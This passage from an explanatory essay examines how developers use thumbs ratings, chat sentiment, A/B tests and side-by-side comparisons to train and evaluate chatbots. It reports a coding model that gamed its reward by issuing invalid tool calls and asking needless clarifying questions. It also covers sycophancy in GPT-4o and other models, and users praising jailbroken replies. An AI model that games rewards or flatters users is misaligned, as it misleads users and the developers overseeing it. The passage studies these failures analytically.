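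During training, Composer also learned two ways to improve the measured signal without any benefit to the user. The system originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a faulty command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed the second problem when the rate of edits fell, and changed the reward.

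Even an accurate signal that a user kept the code does not show that the code is free of hidden flaws, such as unencrypted passwords.

### What the user writes next

Users often react to a reply in their next message, with thanks, a complaint or a correction. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to classify the tone of such messages from developers. They left out the first message of each conversation because it has no earlier reply. In early tests, pasted error messages were mistaken for anger, so the model separated them from the developer's own words.

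The model labeled about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. Together, that is more than 13 times the share of turns that users rated with a thumbs up or down. When two of the researchers classified a sample by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time overall, with 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. If these are shares of the messages that the model put in each class, a quarter of the messages it labeled neutral did express a feeling. Those messages would make up about 19% of all turns, so the 8% total may be a considerable undercount.

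A complaint also doesn't prove that the reply was bad. The researchers point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a subtly wrong one. Developers whose messages were more positive were somewhat more likely to keep using the assistant in the following weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15.

Treating a long conversation as a sign of satisfaction is riskier. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer rewards such signals. They used logs from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, to predict how users would react to a reply. For each new message, they generated 20 candidate replies and kept the one with the best predicted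 reaction.

| Reaction selected for | Lead over the original chatbot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies at all | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | 12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user replies joyfully, in at least 5 words | 9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the share of side-by-side comparisons that the new replies won minus the share they lost. Selecting replies that kept people talking increased controversy without improving quality, perhaps because people also answer provocative replies. Selecting for joy reduced controversy and improved quality. A developer who measured only whether users kept chatting would have missed this difference.

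### Training on single replies

A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or complaint concerns one reply, but the usual loss for a reward model requires a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to train the main model on single replies labelled only "good" or "bad". KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

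For each reply, the method calculates how much more likely training has made it:

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

It then compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of the average r over all the replies the model might give. The value of the reply is

v = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r − z))) if the label is "good"

v = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(z − r))) if the label is "bad"

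The number β sets how quickly the value changes, and in the simplest case the loss is 1 − v. If β is 0.1 and r is 10 above the reference point, the loss is 0.27 for a good reply and 0.73 for a bad one. Training therefore makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. If a crude change moves all the model's replies away from the starting model, z rises too, and the loss on good replies barely falls.

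Real feedback is usually lopsided, so the method gives the two labels different weights. The researchers recommend that the good replies together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones together. With Google's ratio of seven complaints to every thank-you, each thanked reply would count about 7 to 10 times as much as each criticised one.

To test whether the method works without pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt from a public collection, which removed 72% of the training data. The resulting model won 63% of comparisons with a set of reference answers, while a model trained directly on the full set of pairs won 60%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the result is best read as a tie, which is good for a model trained on far less data. Researchers still use the method, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*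 (2026) adapts it for code.

The loss flattens out for replies far from the reference point, so labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned have little effect on training. This limits the damage from accidental clicks, but it may also keep the model from learning from difficult examples that it needs. The pairwise loss, by contrast, gives such cases the most weight.

When users label only one answer to a prompt, the label also mixes the quality of the answer with the difficulty of the request. A rambling answer that names the right capital may get a thumbs up, while the best possible answer to a hopeless tax problem may get a thumbs down. Training on these labels then encourages the rambling and discourages the good advice. If users compared two answers to each prompt, the difficulty would be the same for both. Unlike comparisons, though, single labels and ratings carry some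 information about whether a reply was good enough.

The responses in this test also came from a training dataset, for which people had deliberately judged them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a product come only from the few users who choose to click. OpenAI used such ratings in the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

### Learning from chat logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to train models on the feedback in ordinary conversations. They used logs from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free chatbot service. They counted praise, complaints, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback. By this broad definition, more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback.

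The feedback was hard to find automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had labelled by hand, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for going along with a "jailbreak", an attempt to get it to do something harmful. The researchers therefore focused on criticism. They had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to each prompt whose reply was criticised, either from the prompt alone or with the criticism as a guide, and trained two small, older models on the results. They also tried KTO, labelling praised replies as good and criticised ones as bad. The table gives the results for the WildChat logs.

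| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.2 | 5.1 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, from the prompt alone | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, guided by the criticism | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the criticism helped on MT-Bench's 80 short questions and hurt on WildBench's longer, more detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in detailed requests, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Much of the improvement in the last two rows probably comes from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rather than from the feedback.

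Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback looks unhelpful because the AI models that judge the results fail to detect what it fixes. They inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult prompts. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so it would have deleted every account. Models then revised the faulty answers with different amounts of simulated feedback. The table shows how often the models fixed the error.

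| Model revising the answer | No feedback | Told only that it is wrong | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 49% | 60% | 66% | 81% |

Saying only "that's wrong", which is about as much as a thumbs down conveys, helped a little. An explanation helped much more, but neither a thumbs down nor a pairwise choice includes one.

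The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real criticisms, leaving out matters of personal taste. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain because an AI model decided whether each problem was fixed. Its decisions agreed well with people's for the inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly for the real criticisms (0.24).

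The researchers then looked at the real cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. It chose the one with the fix in only 34% of cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Liu and colleagues also relied on AI judges, so if such judges often miss these fixes, the results may understate the value of feedback in their study.

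The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. When the same judge compared an original answer with a copy that contained an inserted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time, so it could detect most of the errors when little else differed between the answers. The errors that models fail to fix unaided are probably harder to spot. The experiments also tested revision, not training. The researchers expect the benefit to carry over to training, but these results don't show whether it does.

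### What an A/B test requires

A developer can use any of these signals to compare two versions of a model in an A/B test. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the developer can attribute a difference beyond chance to the new version.

Suppose the current version gets 70% positive thumbs and the developer wants to detect a rise to 73%. Each group needs about 3,550 ratings, according to the two-group version of the earlier sample-size formula. If users rate 0.6% of replies, each group needs roughly 590,000 replies.

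The developers in Google's study sent about 97 messages each in nine weeks, so each group would need about 6,100 such developers. The assistant had just over 10,000 users, and only about half were this active, so Google could not have run the test on its own assistant in nine weeks. A chatbot that answers 100 million messages a day would produce enough replies in less than 20 minutes, though a sensible test would run longer to include users at different times of day.

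Users complain in their next message much more often than they give a thumbs up or down. A rise from 70% to 73% positive thumbs reduces the negative share by a tenth, from 30% to 27%. Detecting the same relative reduction in complaints, from 7% of turns to 6.3%, takes about 20,000 turns per group. The true number is higher, because some labels are wrong and messages from the same user aren't independent, but it is probably still far below the 590,000 needed with thumbs.

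A side-by-side test can need fewer judgements than either. Suppose people pick a reply when it is the only satisfactory one and otherwise call a tie. If the two versions succeeded or failed independently on each prompt, detecting the difference between success rates of 70% and 73% would take about 3,550 comparisons. But both versions will usually succeed on easy prompts and fail on hard ones. If exactly one reply is satisfactory on only 10% of prompts, about 870 comparisons are enough. An A/B test lacks this advantage because its two groups ask different questions.

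A/B testing provides evidence about people who see one answer and have a task to finish. But it measures only the behaviour the developer chose to record, so a version that prompts longer conversations can win a test of engagement while serving users worse.

### Interleaving in web search

Search engineers can use interleaving to compare two systems on the same query without asking anyone to choose between them. A coin toss decides which system goes first, and the systems take turns adding their next-best result to a single list. The user clicks on results as usual, and the system whose results attract more clicks wins.

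Interleaving shows every user results from both systems for the same search, which removes the differences between groups that make A/B tests slow. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) cites findings that interleaving is 10 to 100 times more efficient than A/B testing. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity across ten experiments that counted purchases instead of clicks.

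The simplest version can pick the wrong winner, as it did in three of those ten experiments. Suppose system A lists four lamps in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and system B inserts a new lamp, X, to give 1, X, 2, 3. The combined list contains all five. A common rule credits each click to the system that ranked the clicked item higher. A gets credit for lamps 2, 3 and 4, B gets credit only for X, and neither gets credit for lamp 1, which both ranked first. Users who clicked at random would give A three times as much credit as B. Bi and colleagues corrected this by dividing each system's credit by its share of the items that could earn credit.

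Interleaving shares the main limitation of pairwise comparison. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) points out that interleaving estimates which system users prefer, but not how often they would click on either system's results if those were shown alone.

Developers can't easily mix two models' answers the way they mix two sets of search results. A user can open one search result and ignore the rest, but the sentences of an answer depend on one another. If one recipe raises bread with yeast and another with baking soda, a recipe that alternates between their steps will fail even if both originals work. Readers also don't click on the sentences they find useful, so the developer couldn't tell which model's text was more useful.

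The method could suit answers that are lists. A chatbot asked for ten novels could take five from each of two models and record which titles the user asks about next. But the developer would have to rewrite the descriptions in one style, because users might otherwise favour the model that wrote the livelier ones.

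## The case against asking users, premise by premise

A company could get all its comparisons from annotators and testers and never ask a user to choose between two answers. Companies rarely publish their reasons for asking or not asking, so the argument below is a reconstruction. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

1. A request to compare costs users time and attention that they did not come to give.
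2. The users who respond are unrepresentative, careless or both.
3. What people choose in the moment is not always what serves them.
4. Other sources supply enough of the same information.

The conclusion is that a product should not ask.

The premises are stronger together than separately. Even a small burden on users is hard to justify if their choices are unreliable and the developer can learn the same things elsewhere. But most products that collect comparisons do so only occasionally. A critic who thinks they should never do so has to show that the burden of even an occasional comparison outweighs its value.

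### The cost of asking

The time each user spends comparing answers depends on how often the developer asks. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million replies a day and adds a second answer to one reply in 1,000, chosen at random. The developer gets 100,000 chances a day to collect a comparison, while a user who receives ten replies a day sees one about every 100 days. If each comparison takes nearly two minutes, as estimated earlier for long answers, that user spends about seven minutes a year on them.

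The developer also learns less from each extra comparison. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 independent choices, 1 point with 10,000, and 0.3 points with 100,000. The total burden on users grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so the first 10,000 are much easier to justify than the next 90,000. Even if only one user in ten responds, the chatbot in this example collects 10,000 choices a day.

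Random selection will still bother some people too often. If the 100 million replies go to 10 million people at ten a day each, about 23,000 of them will see at least two comparisons in a given week. Someone who receives 100 replies a day will see a comparison every ten days on average. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum gap, such as three months, between requests to the same person.

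Small products have to ask each user more often to get enough comparisons. At the same rate of one comparison per 1,000 replies, a product that gives 100,000 replies a day would show only 100 comparisons a day. Detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 4,900 choices, or 49 days even if everyone responds. Asking ten times as often would cut this to about five days, but someone who receives ten replies a day would then see a comparison about every ten days. A company with a product this small may do better to pay testers.

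The timing of a comparison request can matter more than the total time users spend on comparisons, because a two-minute interruption is far more disruptive in the middle of a hard task or a painful conversation.

Some of the downsides of asking users won't show up in the votes. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of blind votes on AI answers, found that the time an answer took had no detectable effect on the vote but did affect whether people kept asking questions. If a product delays both answers to show them together, the delay gives neither an advantage in the vote, but it may discourage the user from asking a follow-up question.

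The burden on users is therefore a good reason to ask rarely and at suitable moments. It would justify never asking only if the users' choices had almost no value.

### Who answers, and how carefully

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, mostly about the feedback they had given. ChatGPT already had a form of comparison that let users rate a regenerated answer as better, worse or the same, and 63% of respondents had done so at least once. About 76% had given a thumbs up or down, and 29% had written a comment.

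More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools seriously before they tried ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs up or down, and people with experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments, though both associations were weak. Of the 78 people who explained why they had given no feedback, about a third didn't know they could.

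Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited their survey respondents through social media, forums for active users and Prolific, where they screened for people who had given feedback. They warn that the sample isn't representative of ChatGPT's users or of those who give feedback. ChatGPT was only six months old at the time, so most respondents were early adopters. The associations within the sample still suggest that enthusiasts have more influence on feedback than occasional users do.

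Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) provides newer evidence from an app that shows its users side-by-side comparisons during ordinary conversations. Participants had a median age of 31, and 89% had a college degree, far more than in the general population. But a small group of enthusiasts did not dominate the voting. About 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, and those who made fewer than 20 contributed 95% of the total.

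An unusual group of voters does no harm if its members prefer the same answers as everyone else. Suppose 20% of users respond to a comparison, and 60% of them prefer model A. If only 45% of the users who skip would have preferred A, its true win rate is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%

The developer would release the wrong model. Careless picks seem to have been common in Copilot Arena, but they are less dangerous when the order of the outputs is random, because they don't change which model is ahead.

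Skipping biases the votes most when it depends on the answers. If one model writes long answers and busy people skip them, the votes on that model come mainly from patient readers. Scale AI reduces this problem by letting users decline before either answer appears. People who decline may still differ from those who accept, but they can't be reacting to the answers. Users who accept can choose "both good" or "both bad", so they don't have to invent a preference.

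The developer can also correct for differences it can observe. Suppose heavy users make up 30% of users but cast 70% of the votes, and they prefer A 60% of the time while others prefer it 45%. A wins 55.5% of the raw votes, but 49.5% if every user counts equally. Whether to weight users or replies equally depends on whom the developer wants to serve.

The bias can be much worse for thumbs ratings, which users give unprompted. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) mentions a chatbot service where 34% of the feedback was positive, although an estimated 83% of replies were good. Its proposed correction starts by grouping replies by topic. Suppose 90% of replies answer everyday questions and satisfy users 90% of the time, while 10% concern code and satisfy them half the time. If half of all ratings concern code, the raw average is 70%. Weighting each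 topic by its share of replies gives the correct figure of 86%.

This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click within each topic, and usually they are not. Suppose 1,000 replies receive four thumbs up and six thumbs down. These counts are equally consistent with 40% of the replies being satisfactory and 1% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users clicking, or with 90% being satisfactory and dissatisfied users being more than 13 times as likely to click as satisfied ones.

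Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add rough prior knowledge of how often each kind of user clicks. In simulations that used GPT-4's scores as the truth, the corrected estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average. Their other versions, which lacked this knowledge, were off by 22 to 33 points. They argue that operators can get this knowledge from their own feedback channel, but as the example shows, operators cannot tell from the number of clicks alone who chose not to click.

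A side-by-side prompt avoids part of this problem. The developer decides which users see the prompt, so it knows how many declined and on which topics. Each choice also comes from one person judging two answers to the same request, so a user who complains about everything gives neither model an advantage.

The people who would replace users, such as the contractors paid to judge answers for InstructGPT, aren't representative either. The risk of an unrepresentative sample is a reason to choose users carefully and check the results against other evidence, but it is at least as serious for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

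### Approval in the moment

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of users approving of something that didn't serve them. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This tendency to please people at the expense of truth or their interests is called sycophancy.

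OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score responses on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the extra thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training begins to favour flattery even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher.

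Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Such tests usually measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

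Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users in the A/B test had preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

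Withdrawing the update did not end the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had restored.

The ChatGPT update is evidence against relying on short-term approval in any format. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings influenced its training, and the A/B test combined several measures of what users liked. OpenAI could have removed every side-by-side prompt from ChatGPT and still released the same update because of those ratings and how often users returned. Testers noticed the problem after spending time with the model and considering how it ought to behave. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns like theirs, even when A/B tests look good.

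Other studies have found the same weakness in other formats. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. It used an AI model to find conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Users rated these conversations more positively than average, except when they had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements. Those users often said they regretted it, and their ratings were much lower than average. Users who had come to believe something false still gave higher ratings than average, probably because they did not know it was false.

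These ratings don't show what the same users would have thought of a better answer. Two experiments come closer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI 3.66 for respect on average and a highly sycophantic one 4.47. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Even after trying all three, about 55% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

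Voters' choices can also depend on things other than the text. *Worth the Wait?* compared answers that appeared almost at once, because the site had stored them, with answers that appeared gradually. With the text held fixed, rapid display roughly halved the share of decisive wins. The voters explained their choices in terms of the content, so asking them for reasons would not have revealed the cause.

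Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this process in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from the comparisons through the reward model to the trained model's behaviour. Roughly, training increases agreement when the starting model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its other answers.

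For example, suppose people choose an agreeing answer over a frank one 55% of the time, which is a score difference of 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If every agreeing answer scores g higher than every frank one, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(g/k)

where k is the strength of the penalty. With g = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times. A model that agreed in 30% of its answers would then agree in 76%, although people had only slightly preferred agreement.

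This outcome isn't inevitable. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers had little effect on how common such answers were. Unlike users, the reward model did not tend to favour these answers, but it did not select against them either.

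A developer could instead ask users later, when they know how things turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) draws on research in psychology and economics to argue that judgements made after reflection or experience can differ systematically from immediate ones. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But asking later interrupts users again, and a user who followed only one of two answers can't report how the other would have worked out.

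### What only the user knows

If people's approval in the moment is unreliable, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return rates are poor replacements for comparisons, because they depend on it too. This weakens the case against asking users. Its defenders need sources that don't depend on immediate approval, such as automatic checks and expert reviews.

Those sources also have a gap, because only the user knows what the task was for. An annotator can see that an email to a landlord is polite, but not whether the tenant has already sent three polite ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and adds later that it should be vegan. They used an AI model to sort real criticisms, and it classified only 48% as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asked the same question. Many of the rest were probably matters of personal taste or circumstance, which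 annotators would have had to guess.

AI judges don't fill this gap. In a further test with inserted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare two revisions by a smaller model, only one of which had fixed the error. Gemini chose the correct revision 88% of the time when it could fix the error on its own, but only 72% of the time when it needed feedback to fix it. An AI judge is therefore less reliable on the problems where a developer most needs another opinion.

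This doesn't show that the developer needs a pairwise choice. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then writes "make it vegan" explains the problem more clearly than one who just picks the vegan recipe from a pair. A reward model trained on that pick might learn that vegan recipes are better in general. But the pick does record the same user's view of a second answer, which they would otherwise never have seen. An A/B test can only estimate how the answers compare on average, across different people with different requests.

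A user can also know the task without knowing the answer. One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed sometimes held back feedback "because I'm also learning from its response". Another described judging a reply's overall structure as "more of a gut check". Such users may be the best judges of whether an explanation is clear, but not of whether it is true.

Sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, according to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, quoted in Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). But other people know less about the task, so it makes sense to ask users about things that only they can judge, such as whether an email fits the situation, and to have other people judge facts and disputed opinions.

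Other sources can therefore replace user comparisons for many purposes, including most tests of accuracy. They are weaker when a response's success depends on circumstances the prompt leaves out.

### Consent, pay and the right to refuse

Some people would still object to these requests if the choices were perfectly reliable, because they think a company shouldn't make its customers test its product without agreement or pay. The user in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* makes this objection and points out, in a passage written by GPT-4o, that other industries pay people to take part in focus groups. The passage also calls the practice "exploitative", but GPT-4o is known for agreeing with its users, so its opinion adds little support.

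Each person does little unpaid work, but the total is large. At $10 an hour, a comparison that takes about two minutes is worth about 32 cents. A user who sees one every 100 days would give the company a little over $1 of work a year. The 100,000 daily comparisons in the earlier example would be worth almost $12 million a year if everyone read both answers. Many people do such small favours willingly, and they may benefit from a better model later. This is a reasonable defence if people can easily refuse, but a poor one if they have to choose an answer before they can continue.

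It is harder to claim that users consented when a click also shares data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users can stop the company from training on their conversations, but if they give feedback, such as a thumbs up, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If a side-by-side choice counts as feedback, someone who taps the better of two recipes could also be sharing a medical question from earlier in the chat. It would be fairer to tell users this beside the comparison, or to keep only the last prompt and the two answers unless the user agreed to share more.

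A product should at least offer a skip button, which works best before the second answer appears, as in Scale AI's app. If the button appears only afterwards, the user has already had to wait and work out what to do. A lasting off switch would also spare users repeated requests. The developer would lose some unwilling voters, whose choices were likely to be careless anyway, but would also get less feedback from users with little patience for long answers. With their consent, it could partly make up for this by tracking what such users do with ordinary replies.

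Opt-in panels offer the clearest consent. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to let interested users test some models before release. Members of such a panel could compare answers to their own questions when it suits them, and the company could pay them. Even *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, one of the angriest complaints about these comparisons, comes from a user who wants to give feedback and asks for a text box to explain each choice.

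Panel volunteers tend to be enthusiasts. A company can reduce this bias by inviting users at random and paying them, so that interest in AI is not the only reason to join. It can also run very few comparisons in the product and check whether the panel's preferences match those results. If they do, it can rely mainly on the panel.

Panels can also collect the reasons for a preference, which a click doesn't record. OpenAI has released a dataset called CoVal, for which members of the public wrote and rated criteria for good answers to particular prompts. One version keeps the full range of criteria, including conflicting ones, while the other keeps four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. Writing and rating criteria takes more effort than choosing between two answers, which is a good reason to ask people who have agreed to do it.

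None of these measures gives users a say in what the company is trying to build. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that feedback buttons treat people as separate sources of data, because users can't discuss their answers with one another or revise them later. In their survey, social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons for writing a comment, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harm when it launched ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu recommend ongoing discussions with the groups that AI affects. Such discussions are a good way to decide what a model should be for, but they can't show which of two versions writes a clearer email.

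The case for not asking users at all is strongest in sensitive conversations. The developer also loses little by leaving these out, because users' approval is often least trustworthy there. In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs or taking over their decisions. A person in distress may well prefer the answer that confirms their fears, so a developer who wants to know which answer is better should ask a clinician.
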